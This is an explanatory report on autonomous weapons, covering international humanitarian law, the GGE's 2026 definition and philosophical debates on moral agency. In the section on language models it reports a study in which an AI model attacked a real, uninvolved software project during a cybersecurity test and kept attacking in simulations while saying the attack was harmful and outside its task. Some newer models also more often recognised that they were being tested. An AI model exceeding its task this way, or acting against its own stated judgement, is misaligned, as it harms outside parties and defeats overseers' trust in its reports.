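# Autonomous weapons and other automated decisions made without moral agency: control, accountability and governance

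## What an autonomous weapon is and which law governs it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. An early, simple example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and entered service in 1980. Newer systems search wide areas for radars or vehicles. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in battle.

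None of these machines has moral agency, the capacity to understand moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for what one does. Nor can they show moral regard, which means treating a person's life and interests as reasons that count in themselves. Yet a machine can now select and kill a person, which raises the question of whether people can still govern its use responsibly. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues instead that the existing law of war limits where, when and how armed forces may use such weapons, but gives no ground for a blanket ban.

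Suppose an army unit launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target. The unit sets it to attack military vehicles anywhere in a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours. Late in the second hour, it dives on a civilian bus. Nobody in the unit aimed at the bus or knew it was there.

### From sensor to strike

The munition first senses the ground below with a camera, heat seeker or radar receiver. Software then classifies each object in view, typically by scoring how closely it resembles a known type. It checks the result against a target profile, which describes the permitted targets, and a minimum score, both of which people set before launch. If an object passes, the munition engages it by tracking it, diving and exploding.

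The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes a widespread working assumption that such weapons do not define their own target sets. People choose a category and the machine looks for members of it. In the example, the unit chose "military vehicles" and the munition selected the bus. The target profile uses features such as outline, size and heat as stand-ins for the legal idea of a military vehicle, which it cannot contain. A bus may share enough of these features to match the profile.

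The risk of a false match grows with the time and area of the search because the munition examines more vehicles. Suppose the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in a thousand, and the munition examines a thousand of them during its two hours. If the errors are independent and nothing else triggers a strike first, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Halving both the duration and the area, so that the munition examines about 250 civilian vehicles, reduces the chance to about 22 percent. These figures are invented to illustrate how an error rate that looks tiny in a test can make an accident likely on a long mission.

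People can be involved at different points in this sequence. With a human *in the loop*, the munition finds a candidate, sends back an image and waits for someone to approve the attack. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks unless someone monitoring it cancels in time. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after launch, either because there is no radio link or because the attack happens too fast. These labels describe how a weapon is controlled more than the weapon itself. Enemy jamming can move the same munition from in the loop to out of the loop within seconds, depending on what its makers programmed it to do when the signal drops.

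### The duties that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armed conflict is fought, covers new weapons as well as old ones. Its duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals. Machines have no duties under it, as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states explicitly. That document is a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties.

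Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, so a bus carrying civilians to work may not be attacked. Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military gain. If the munition had found an army fuel truck parked beside the bus, this rule would have determined whether the attack was lawful. Precautions are duties of care that apply alongside both rules. The main one here is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

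A mistaken strike is therefore not automatically a crime or even a breach of the law. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari, recounts that the appeals judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. That test works for a soldier with binoculars, but it is hard to apply to the loitering munition, because the last human decision was made before there was a specific object to consider.

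Sari analyses this problem by dividing verification into four steps: gathering information on a possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one the weapon will strike. Before launch, the unit can determine that enemy army trucks are lawful targets, but it can't confirm that a shape on a road at minute 110 is an army truck. With Israel's Harpy, for example, a munition that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, people load the library of hostile radar signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon then finds and checks the particular radar, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari concludes that the operator cannot completely fulfil the duty to verify when switching the system on.

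The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, takes the opposite view, arguing that humans must make legal judgements and may not delegate them to a machine process. Because humans are no longer involved after activation, the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. Sari objects that this requires the user to check something that does not exist yet. He adds that, applied strictly, this requirement would make every autonomous weapon illegal, whereas the ICRC wants to prohibit only some and restrict the rest.

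The objection has logical force, but the ICRC answers that in practice a person can vouch in advance for what will happen if the area, time and target types are kept narrow enough. A gun firing at missiles over open sea comes much closer to meeting that condition than the two-hour mission over roads with civilian traffic, which does not meet it. The mission also does poorly by Sari's standard, because he would let a machine do part of the verifying only where the operator can anticipate how it will perform and explain afterwards how it did. He sees three ways to handle duties that arise after launch. The system can hand the decision back to a person, which slows it down. It can make the assessment itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or its programmers can have it break off whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, but then it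 will often return without attacking anything.

The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, supplements these specific duties. Under it, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty rule covers are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners rely on the clause to argue that killing by machine can be unlawful even when it hits the right target. Their opponents answer that the clause fills gaps between rules and has never by itself outlawed a weapon.

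Legal review comes first. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty added to the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, though its armed forces review weapons under their own regulations. Türkiye has not joined either. A United Nations transcript made by speech recognition records it saying, before the GGE finished its work, that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Sari and many others regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

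All this concerns armed conflict. If a police force flew the same munition, human rights law would govern its use. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that this law is much stricter, allowing officers to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

### Four ways to draw the line

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes a weapon that a human supervises, because it can attack without that human's input. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these include many "fire and forget" missiles, which guide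 themselves to a target a person chose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes keeping these definitions and updating them.

The ICRC uses nearly the same verbs, describing weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". It adds that this matters because, once activated, the weapon reacts to its surroundings using a generalised target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. This concern applies to very simple devices as well as sophisticated ones.

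In its 2018 position paper to the GGE, China listed five basic features of autonomous weapons: a lethal payload; no human intervention or control during the entire task; no way to stop the device once it has started; indiscriminate effect, meaning it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and evolution, meaning it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Few if any weapons in service have all five. In 2022 China used the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and treated those that people can suspend at any time as acceptable. A government that promises to ban only the unacceptable kind gives up almost nothing, because IHL already forbids weapons that kill regardless of their target.

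The newest characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system is in paragraph 25 of a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) that the GGE negotiated and adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, gives the wording. The system consists of at least one weapon and other technical parts "operating together". It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

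The key words in the definition are "is capable of". Before the adoption, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded an understanding that they apply to everything after them and that a design's purpose or main function is irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or main function and had not adopted them. This also largely settles a dispute over lethality. The United States and South Korea wanted the main sentence to refer to lethal force, while Panama objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL. They got a reference to loss of life, but it depends on capability, so a munition able to kill still counts when it destroys an empty truck. Sub-paragraph (b), which concerns effects, is to be read alongside that reference.

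Sari sees a problem with this breadth. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station sending data to a missile battery. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any sensor may send data to any launcher, assets that are not weapons might become parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could contribute to a strike, and might then need legal review. The Chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

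### "Identify" and "a specific group of targets"

The GGE argued for two years about whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage". It removed the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. An extra verb can narrow the category of weapons covered. If a system counts only when it performs all three functions alone, a state could have a person do a nominal part of the identifying, such as confirming the type of vehicle to look for, and declare the weapon outside the rules. Italy's delegate did read the three verbs as requiring autonomy in every function. South Africa wanted the text to say "positively Identify", hoping to build in some certainty about the target. That wording could have had the perverse effect of excluding machines too crude to identify anything positively.

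Sari would have dropped the word "identify". No weapon identifies its targets entirely alone, because people write the profile and set the threshold. In his view, "select" should include identification, and the useful test is whether a human or the machine chooses the specific target.

Sub-paragraph (a) is meant to apply that test, and it led to the other dispute. Its first sentence says that a system still fits the characterisation even if humans have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Its second sentence excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets", a phrase the Chair proposed. The Chair considered this wording a stylistic change, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the talks on 31 August.

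Several delegations disagreed. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Bangladesh asked for "a group of specific targets" instead. It thought the Chair's word order could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, while its own would mean that a human had chosen each one. Ireland, supporting Brazil, raised a problem that neither word order would solve. The longer a system operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. A unit may correctly identify a column of army trucks at noon, but by two o'clock the trucks may have left and a bus may be on the same road.

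The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2021), describes a version of the US Army's ATACMS missile, designed decades ago to carry six submunitions to a group of armoured vehicles that an operator had selected. Each submunition would then search for a vehicle and attack it unaided, so the operator chose the group but not the individual targets. The understanding that the Chair recorded just before the adoption suggests that such a weapon would not count as autonomous. Under that understanding, "a specific group" is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon still counts if personnel specify only a category and the system works out which objects within it to attack. "Military vehicles in this square" is a category, so the loitering munition counts.

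### Which weapons each definition catches

The table applies the four definitions to familiar systems. The drone appears twice because its classification depends on what it does once its pilot has gone.

| System | US directive | ICRC | China, 2018 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, excluded by name | Yes, in crude form | No | Unclear |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
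| Radar-hunting munition sent to search an area | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drone that loses its link and homes on the target its pilot chose | No, semi-autonomous | No | No | Probably not |
| Drone that loses its link and finds a new target | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| System that only recommends targets | No | No | No | No |

The definitions disagree most about landmines. A mine goes off in response to its surroundings, without any human choosing the victim, and the ICRC has long described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In August 2026 it asked the GGE to ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that comes from treaty definitions of an anti-personnel mine. Under paragraph 25, the answer depends on whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything. In the ordinary sense it does not, but sub-paragraph (c) leaves the characterisation open to later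 understandings. This uncertainty does little practical harm because separate treaties cover mines.

Close-in guns such as the Phalanx make governments wary of a broad ban. In automatic mode, the Phalanx searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. Its makers built it to stop missiles, but that does not exempt it under paragraph 25, because it can also shoot down crewed aircraft. China's list excludes it, if only because sailors can switch it off.

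Whether the radar-hunting weapon is autonomous depends on its orders. It resembles any guided missile when it is sent to attack one radar that an officer has located, but it selects its own target when it is sent to search an area for any radar that is transmitting. The US directive applies in both cases because its scope clause, reproduced in an annotated edition by CNAS (2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons and expressly includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

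Paragraph 25 works less well for the drone. Its main sentence is about what a system can do, but the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) depends on what people did before a particular attack. A drone whose software could find a new target, but whose pilot had already locked on to a tank, fits the main sentence and also qualifies for the exclusion. The same model could therefore be an autonomous weapon in one attack but not in another, and an investigator might need its flight log to tell which.

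Software that only recommends targets falls outside all four, because a human must decide to act on its output before any attack happens. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, drew the same conclusion from an earlier GGE draft, and mentioned Israel's reported use of such decision-support systems in Gaza. The exclusion depends entirely on that human decision. If the software is connected to an armed drone and given a setting that approves its recommendations automatically, the combined system can do everything paragraph 25 describes, whether or not anyone has turned the setting on.

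Whether a weapon meets one of these definitions does not determine whether it is lawful. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind people who use a mine or a target list just as they bind the unit with the loitering munition. A definition determines who must follow any extra rules that states may agree to add, such as limits on area and duration or a requirement of human control. The ICRC wants one of those rules to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would protect the bus in the ICRC's illustration, which became a lawful target while it carried soldiers but had returned to civilian use before the strike. It would not protect the bus in the earlier example, because the unit had already specified military vehicles and the software mistook the bus for one.

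## Moral agency and the objection to killing without it

Suppose that the loitering munition makes no mistake. It finds an enemy army truck on an empty road, dives on it and kills the driver, a soldier whom the unit may lawfully attack. Many critics of autonomous weapons hold that something is still wrong with this death, because nobody decided that this man should die and the machine that picked him out could not understand what killing him meant. If they are right, better sensors would not remove the objection, though armies might still have a reason to use a weapon that made far fewer mistakes. The objection rests on two claims: that the munition lacks moral agency, and that killing a person without it is wrong.

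### What moral agency requires

Accounts of moral agency usually include four conditions. A soldier aiming a rifle at the same truck when the driver climbs out and raises his hands could meet all of them. She *understands* that he is surrendering and that a shot would kill him. She is *responsive to reasons* if his surrender counts, for her, against firing, so that she would have acted differently had he reached for a gun. She has *control* because she can lower the rifle. She is *answerable* because other people can ask her afterwards why she fired or held back, and can fairly praise or blame her. The munition might also break off its dive, but only if its makers had included raised hands among the patterns that end an attack.

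The word "autonomous" causes confusion here because engineers use it for a machine that operates without someone steering it. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes the robots and drone swarms of the near future as autonomous in this mechanical sense, and contrasts this with moral autonomy, the capacity to choose the principles and goals one lives by. Such weapons get their goals from people. The post defends building them, so people on both sides accept that these machines are not moral agents. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reviews eight philosophical meanings of "autonomy" and finds that only self-governance and responsiveness to reasons bear on moral agency. The ability to move without help is not relevant, since even a tornado has it.

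Intelligence is also not enough for moral agency. A system can be very good at reaching a goal without being able to judge whether the goal is worth reaching. Véliz cites psychopaths as human evidence. Some have higher IQs than most people and can discuss moral arguments, but they feel no remorse, and she concludes that they cannot appreciate morality. Psychologists disagree, however, about whether psychopaths fail to understand moral reasons or understand them and do not care.

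Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is also different from moral agency. A newborn baby feels pain, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible for anything, so consciousness alone does not make a moral agent. People disagree much more about whether a moral agent must be conscious.

### Agency without a mind

The best-known case for agency without a mind is Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). It defines agency relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. At that level, something is an agent if it changes state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), can change state without one (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). To judge its morality, the observer sets a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold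 and evil if any action violates it.

The munition is interactive because it turns when its camera picks up a shape, and autonomous because it starts a new search leg when its timer runs out. It would also be adaptive if its software adjusted its own matching rules in flight. If the threshold is "no civilian vehicles struck", the munition that destroyed the army truck was good and the one that hit the bus was evil. None of this requires a mind. Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, and they count animals and organisations as possible moral agents on the same terms.

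Whether a system counts as a moral agent can depend on who is observing it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* compares the view of a user, who sees only what a system does, with that of its designer, who sees the table of instructions that controls it. If the system cannot modify the table, then to the designer it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. This would apply to a munition whose makers froze its software before delivery, however independent it looked to the unit that launched it.

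Véliz rejects mindless morality. She argues that a philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, could not be a moral agent. In her view, acting for a moral reason means acting because something matters to you, and nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. A robot might carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's aching arms would be an instruction to the robot rather than a reason to help. She adds that a killer robot cannot think over the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist.

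Véliz also denies that agency can be separated from responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders propose. In her view, identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target of praise or blame. Punishing a robot would be only for show, and calling it an agent would draw attention away from the people who built and used it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues more practically that engineers should want military robots to interpret and respond to human expressions of blame, because such robots would be easier to correct. But a robot that improves after being blamed does not therefore owe anyone an answer, and Véliz is concerned with that obligation.

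This disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders do not claim that their agents understand or care about anything, and Véliz accepts that algorithms can do great good and harm. Critics of machine killing say that the driver's life should matter to whoever decides to take it, and an agent that only stays on the right side of a threshold does not give it that kind of weight. They could therefore accept the 2004 definition and keep their objection.

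Véliz's claim that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is the part of her case that is easier to dispute. She admits that she cannot prove algorithms lack sentience and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they have it. That seems fair for a missile seeker. Her claim that an entity must have felt pain to understand why pain matters is harder to defend, and someone who thinks morality is mainly a matter of reasoning will not accept it.

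### Language models that discuss ethics

Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, because people can only program it one way or another. That claim is harder to defend for language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing and can appear, from the outside, to respond to reasons. If someone tells one that the driver has raised his hands, it can change its recommendation and explain the rule that protects people who surrender.

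Véliz could reply that new text might be just another instruction, and that psychopaths also talk fluently about moral arguments. Neither reply would persuade a functionalist, who thinks that being a moral agent consists in acting like one. But a functionalist has to consider everything the system does, and answering questions about ethics is only a small part of that.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in October 2026 (AISI, 2026), describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. They let the model continue with its task and, separately, asked it about the target. As they added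 evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person, the model more often answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task, but it attacked just as often. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their actions.

So a system can give the right moral answer in an interview and still not act on it. An army that questioned a targeting system about the law of war and got excellent replies would have learned little about how it would behave two hours into a mission. Another result fits Véliz's distinction between reasons and instructions rather well. Facts about the person at risk did not reduce the attacks, but when the researchers explicitly told the model that it should not attack, it stopped in most runs.

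The model acted against its stated judgement, but that does not show it lacks moral agency. People often act against their own judgement, and we call them weak-willed or wicked, criticisms that apply only to agents. It is also unclear whether the model made any judgement while it was attacking. In many runs where models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people, and Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. These models are more like a soldier who never asks who is in the building than one who knows and fires anyway. The experiments concerned cybersecurity tasks, relied heavily on the models' own statements and gave no evidence about whether a model feels anything. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the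 models' values had improved.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics of machine killing put their case in different ways, but most versions share a structure:

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone treats that person's life as a reason against the killing and judges that other reasons outweigh it.
2. Only a moral agent can do this.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a moral agent.
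4. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills a person, no human has weighed that person's life either.
5. Such a killing is therefore wrong in at least one respect, even if the target is lawful and the weapon accurate.

A comparison with a criminal court makes the opening premise plausible. If a judge convicts a defendant on a coin toss and the defendant happens to be guilty, the verdict is correct, but the defendant still has a complaint because nobody considered the case. The critics think the truck driver has a similar but far more serious complaint.

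The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, based the premise on the human right to life. In 2012 he argued that nobody can legitimately give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. He held that this authority must stay with a human, who has a duty to make a considered and informed decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. Asaro added that human presence alone does not guarantee such deliberation, because a badly trained person approving a list of targets under time pressure may be no better than an automaton.

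Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, appealed to dignity. In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they could comply with the law and on average saved lives. Heyns thought that such decisions call for a human being who grasps what a life is worth and might show mercy. The munition detects the driver as part of a heat pattern that scores above a threshold, and it would treat a parked truck with a warm engine the same way, so on this view the driver dies as an object. Heyns wrote that if the practice is inherently wrong, no level of technical skill could justify it, which is a stronger conclusion than step 5.

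In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument, based on just war theory, which requires people who fight to have the right intention as well as a lawful target. They imagined a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because it will let him kill members of a group he hates. He obeys every rule and shoots only enemy soldiers, yet most people think there is something wrong with his killing. They also imagined a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does, and argued that a machine is like him. On leading theories, to take something as a reason is either to have an attitude resembling a belief about it or to have it strike you as important when you think about what to do. They held that a machine can do neither.

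Armies already contain some sociopaths, but the three philosophers answered that foreseeing that a few will get through recruitment is very different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight, and that deploying autonomous weapons is a policy. Their conclusion is more modest than Heyns's. They hold that the lack of right reasons always counts against using such a weapon, but that other considerations can outweigh it. Strawser had defended remotely piloted drones in 2010 by arguing that commanders in a just war should not expose soldiers to unnecessary risk, as the Blog of the APA recounts, and that consideration would also favour autonomous weapons.

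### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's separate argument for premise 3 in two steps. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning it can be reduced to a complete list of principles. The second is that moral judgement is not codifiable, from which they conclude that no machine can exercise it.

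The claim that morality cannot be fully codified has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. Even John Stuart Mill, who believed in a single supreme principle, accepted that rules of conduct always need exceptions. Proportionality in war is an example, because no formula gives the number of civilian deaths that would be excessive for destroying one ammunition depot. Véliz, who shares this view, illustrates it with a program that must not make people cry. Its designers discover that vaccinating children makes them cry, so they add an exception, and later they find another case that needs one. However many exceptions they add, the program still follows a substitute for morality, which fails in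 situations they did not foresee.

The weak step is the assumption that a machine can do only what someone has spelled out for it. Danaher pointed out that a machine might infer moral principles from many sample cases without anyone writing them down, and that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. He was also wary of claims about what artificial intelligence can never do "in principle", because people have so often refuted them. Language models have confirmed his first point. They handle many subtle cases in conversation, although nobody wrote a complete moral code for them. Learning does not guarantee good judgement in cases unlike any in the training data, but researchers have to measure how often it fails in such cases, because philosophers cannot settle that in advance.

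This does not defeat the right-reasons argument, which never depended on the machine getting the answer wrong. Purves and his colleagues distinguished mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision, and moral mistakes, and they conceded that machines might make fewer of the first two. On their view, a machine could even conform perfectly to morality without acting for moral reasons. Anyone who defends premise 3 on this basis returns to the dispute between Véliz and the functionalists. That dispute matters little for the weapons armies have fielded so far. A seeker that compares radar signals with a library, for example, has no moral judgement on any theory, except in the thin sense of Floridi and Sanders.

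### Artillery, mines and indifferent soldiers

Premise 1 seems to condemn far too much. An artillery shell has no regard for the people it kills, and the gunner who fires it over a hill may never see them. The same is true of mines and cruise missiles. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that although many people find killing by machine grotesque, critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or another human kills him. They ask whether this worry differs from worries about long-distance weapons that humans guide.

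The usual reply is that the gunner chooses where and when a shell strikes, whereas the munition itself picks the truck. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conceded that, by this reasoning, a landmine with a sensor that can tell soldiers from civilians faces a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the mine with the sensor chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They added that sparing civilians could still make it the better weapon overall. Even so, it is odd to say that a sensor that saves a child's life also introduces a new wrong, which suggests that people are troubled by more than the machine's choosing.

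Skerker and colleagues propose a different explanation. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who run the same risk and can understand the value of what they take. A commander cannot pass the privilege of attacking them on to a robot. The proposal explains why artillery is acceptable, since a human gunner still exercises the privilege. But nobody ever negotiated these terms. A sceptic can say that soldiers accept the risk of death from any lawful weapon the enemy has, and that the theory assumes the restriction to human attackers that it is supposed to justify.

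Robert Sparrow, another philosopher critical of these weapons, grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for letting machines select targets, at least in some restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually admitted. But he still defends the intuition that something about it is ethically problematic. A critic could also accept the comparison and say that shelling an area without knowing who is there has always been morally bad in this way. That position is consistent, but the objection then applies to much of modern war, not only to autonomous weapons.

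Human soldiers raise a related difficulty, because many kill out of fear, anger or habit, or on orders, without giving the enemy's life any thought. Defenders of the argument reply that such a soldier still has the *capacity* for regard. The driver who raises his hands has some chance of reaching it, and an officer can appeal to it. This difference is real before the shot, but it is much less clear what it amounts to afterwards, since a driver killed by an indifferent soldier received no more consideration than one killed by a munition. If premise 1 requires actual regard, many ordinary battlefield killings fail it, but if only the capacity is required, the premise no longer guarantees what seemed valuable, which was that somebody weighed this life. The comparison with recruiting sociopaths avoids the dilemma by shifting the complaint from the single killing to the state that chooses how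 its killing is done, but humans make that choice and can make it with care.

### Whether the sender's regard is enough

Premise 4 can be challenged here. The officer who launches the munition is a moral agent and may think hard about the people who will be on those roads. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case someone delegates a task to an agent they do not then directly control, and there are already moral and legal ways to deal with that. MacIntosh makes one exception, which is that the limits of the technology at a given time affect what counts as delegating responsibly.

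A soldier on patrol is a useful deputy partly because she brings her own moral agency to situations her commander did not foresee. If a driver climbs out of a truck, she can respond even though nobody mentioned this in the briefing. An autonomous munition can draw only on what people gave it before launch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that philosophical accounts of responsibility usually describe a person whose action has well-defined and direct consequences. Launching a weapon to search a hundred square kilometres for two hours is not much like that, which also makes it harder to say whom to blame if it goes wrong.

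Still, the objection shows that whether premise 4 is true depends on how an autonomous weapon is used. An officer who sends a munition against trucks on one stretch of road for the next five minutes, after a drone has shown a military convoy there, has considered those drivers about as closely as a gunner ever does. An officer who sends it out for two hours over a large area has considered only a category of target, not the particular people who may fall into it. Asaro's demand for a decision about the lives at stake in every use of force would probably rule out the second mission and might allow the first. If regard can come from the sender, the argument supports limits on time, area and targets better than it supports a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets. Such limits would not have satisfied Heyns, who wanted a human to be able to hold back at the moment of killing.

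### What dignity adds

Critics of the dignity argument say that the word is too vague to support a prohibition. In 2016, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher warned against stretching it. He argued that an offence against dignity, in the word's central use, is something like humiliation or degradation, and that it makes no obvious difference to people under attack whether the aircraft above them has a crew. In 2019, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviewed the meanings of dignity and found that autonomous weapons offend against it in several senses, though so do other weapons and technologies. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of argument rather than rely on dignity alone.

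Birnbacher's point about the victim is less damaging than it looks, because people can be wronged without noticing. The defendant in the coin-toss trial is wronged even though he might go to prison believing that the judge had read every page. Sharkey's point is harder to answer, because if bombing from a great height also treats people as objects, dignity does not distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. The best reply is to drop the word "dignity" and object specifically that nobody weighed this particular victim's life. But that objection restates premise 1 and faces the same difficulties over artillery and indifferent soldiers. Dignity may explain why people care about the premise, but it does not independently support it.

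### A weapon that attacks only machines, and a machine that refuses a benefit

The argument gives no reason to object to a gun that selects and shoots down only uncrewed drones. Like the munition, the gun has no regard for anyone, but it does not select any person to kill, so premise 1 does not apply. Falling debris might kill someone, but the people who set up the gun can weigh that side effect in advance, as they would with any other weapon. The GGE's new characterisation would still include the gun if it is capable of killing. Anyone who wants rules for such a gun has to defend them on grounds other than this argument, such as safety.

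A crewed warship is a harder case. The ICRC's proposed rules would allow an autonomous weapon to attack the ship but not a soldier on foot, even though the crew would die with as little consideration as the soldier would. One could defend this distinction by arguing that a commander can reasonably judge in advance that anyone operating an enemy warship is a lawful target, whereas a man on foot may be wounded, surrendering or not a soldier. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns what people can know beforehand and has little to do with whether the weapon is a moral agent.

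Suppose that software refuses a woman's claim for disability benefit and no official looks at it. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, say that people will increasingly hand morally important decisions over to machines, including decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens. Véliz describes software that finds poor and troubled people and shows them advertisements for expensive, nearly worthless college courses, with no capacity to consider whether it should. Asaro thought that arguments similar to his might apply to automated eviction and the denial of healthcare. If a lack of moral regard makes killing wrong, it seems that it should count against these decisions too.

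Offices have long used computers to turn down claims. Some would take this as proof that the argument goes too far, but the argument can accommodate the differences between the cases. An official can reconsider the woman's claim next week, whereas nobody can reconsider the driver's death. Human consideration can therefore still do some good after a claim is rejected, which is one reason for giving people a right to a human decision. Much also depends on the kind of rule involved. If a pension starts at 67, a computer that rejects a 50-year-old has missed nothing, because the rule depends only on date of birth. But it takes judgement to decide whether an illness prevents a particular woman from working, or whether a man crawling away from a burning truck is still fighting.

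An opponent can accept all this and still say that the lack of regard plays no part in the explanation. On this view, people dislike disability software because it gets difficult cases wrong, and they would stop objecting if it got them right. The two sides disagree about correct refusals. Suppose the woman really was ineligible, but she asked for someone to hear her and got only a program. If she has no complaint, neither does the driver whom the munition correctly identified, and the moral objection to autonomous weapons reduces to a worry about mistakes. If she has even a small complaint, then others owe her more than a correct decision, and the driver has the same kind of complaint with his life at stake.

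## Whether greater accuracy would answer the objection

If the moral objection is only about mistakes, a machine that made fewer of them than soldiers do would answer it. Soldiers fight tired and frightened, and they sometimes kill the wrong people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls his US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. He still argues for human judgement, but defenders of autonomous weapons treat such cases as evidence against it.

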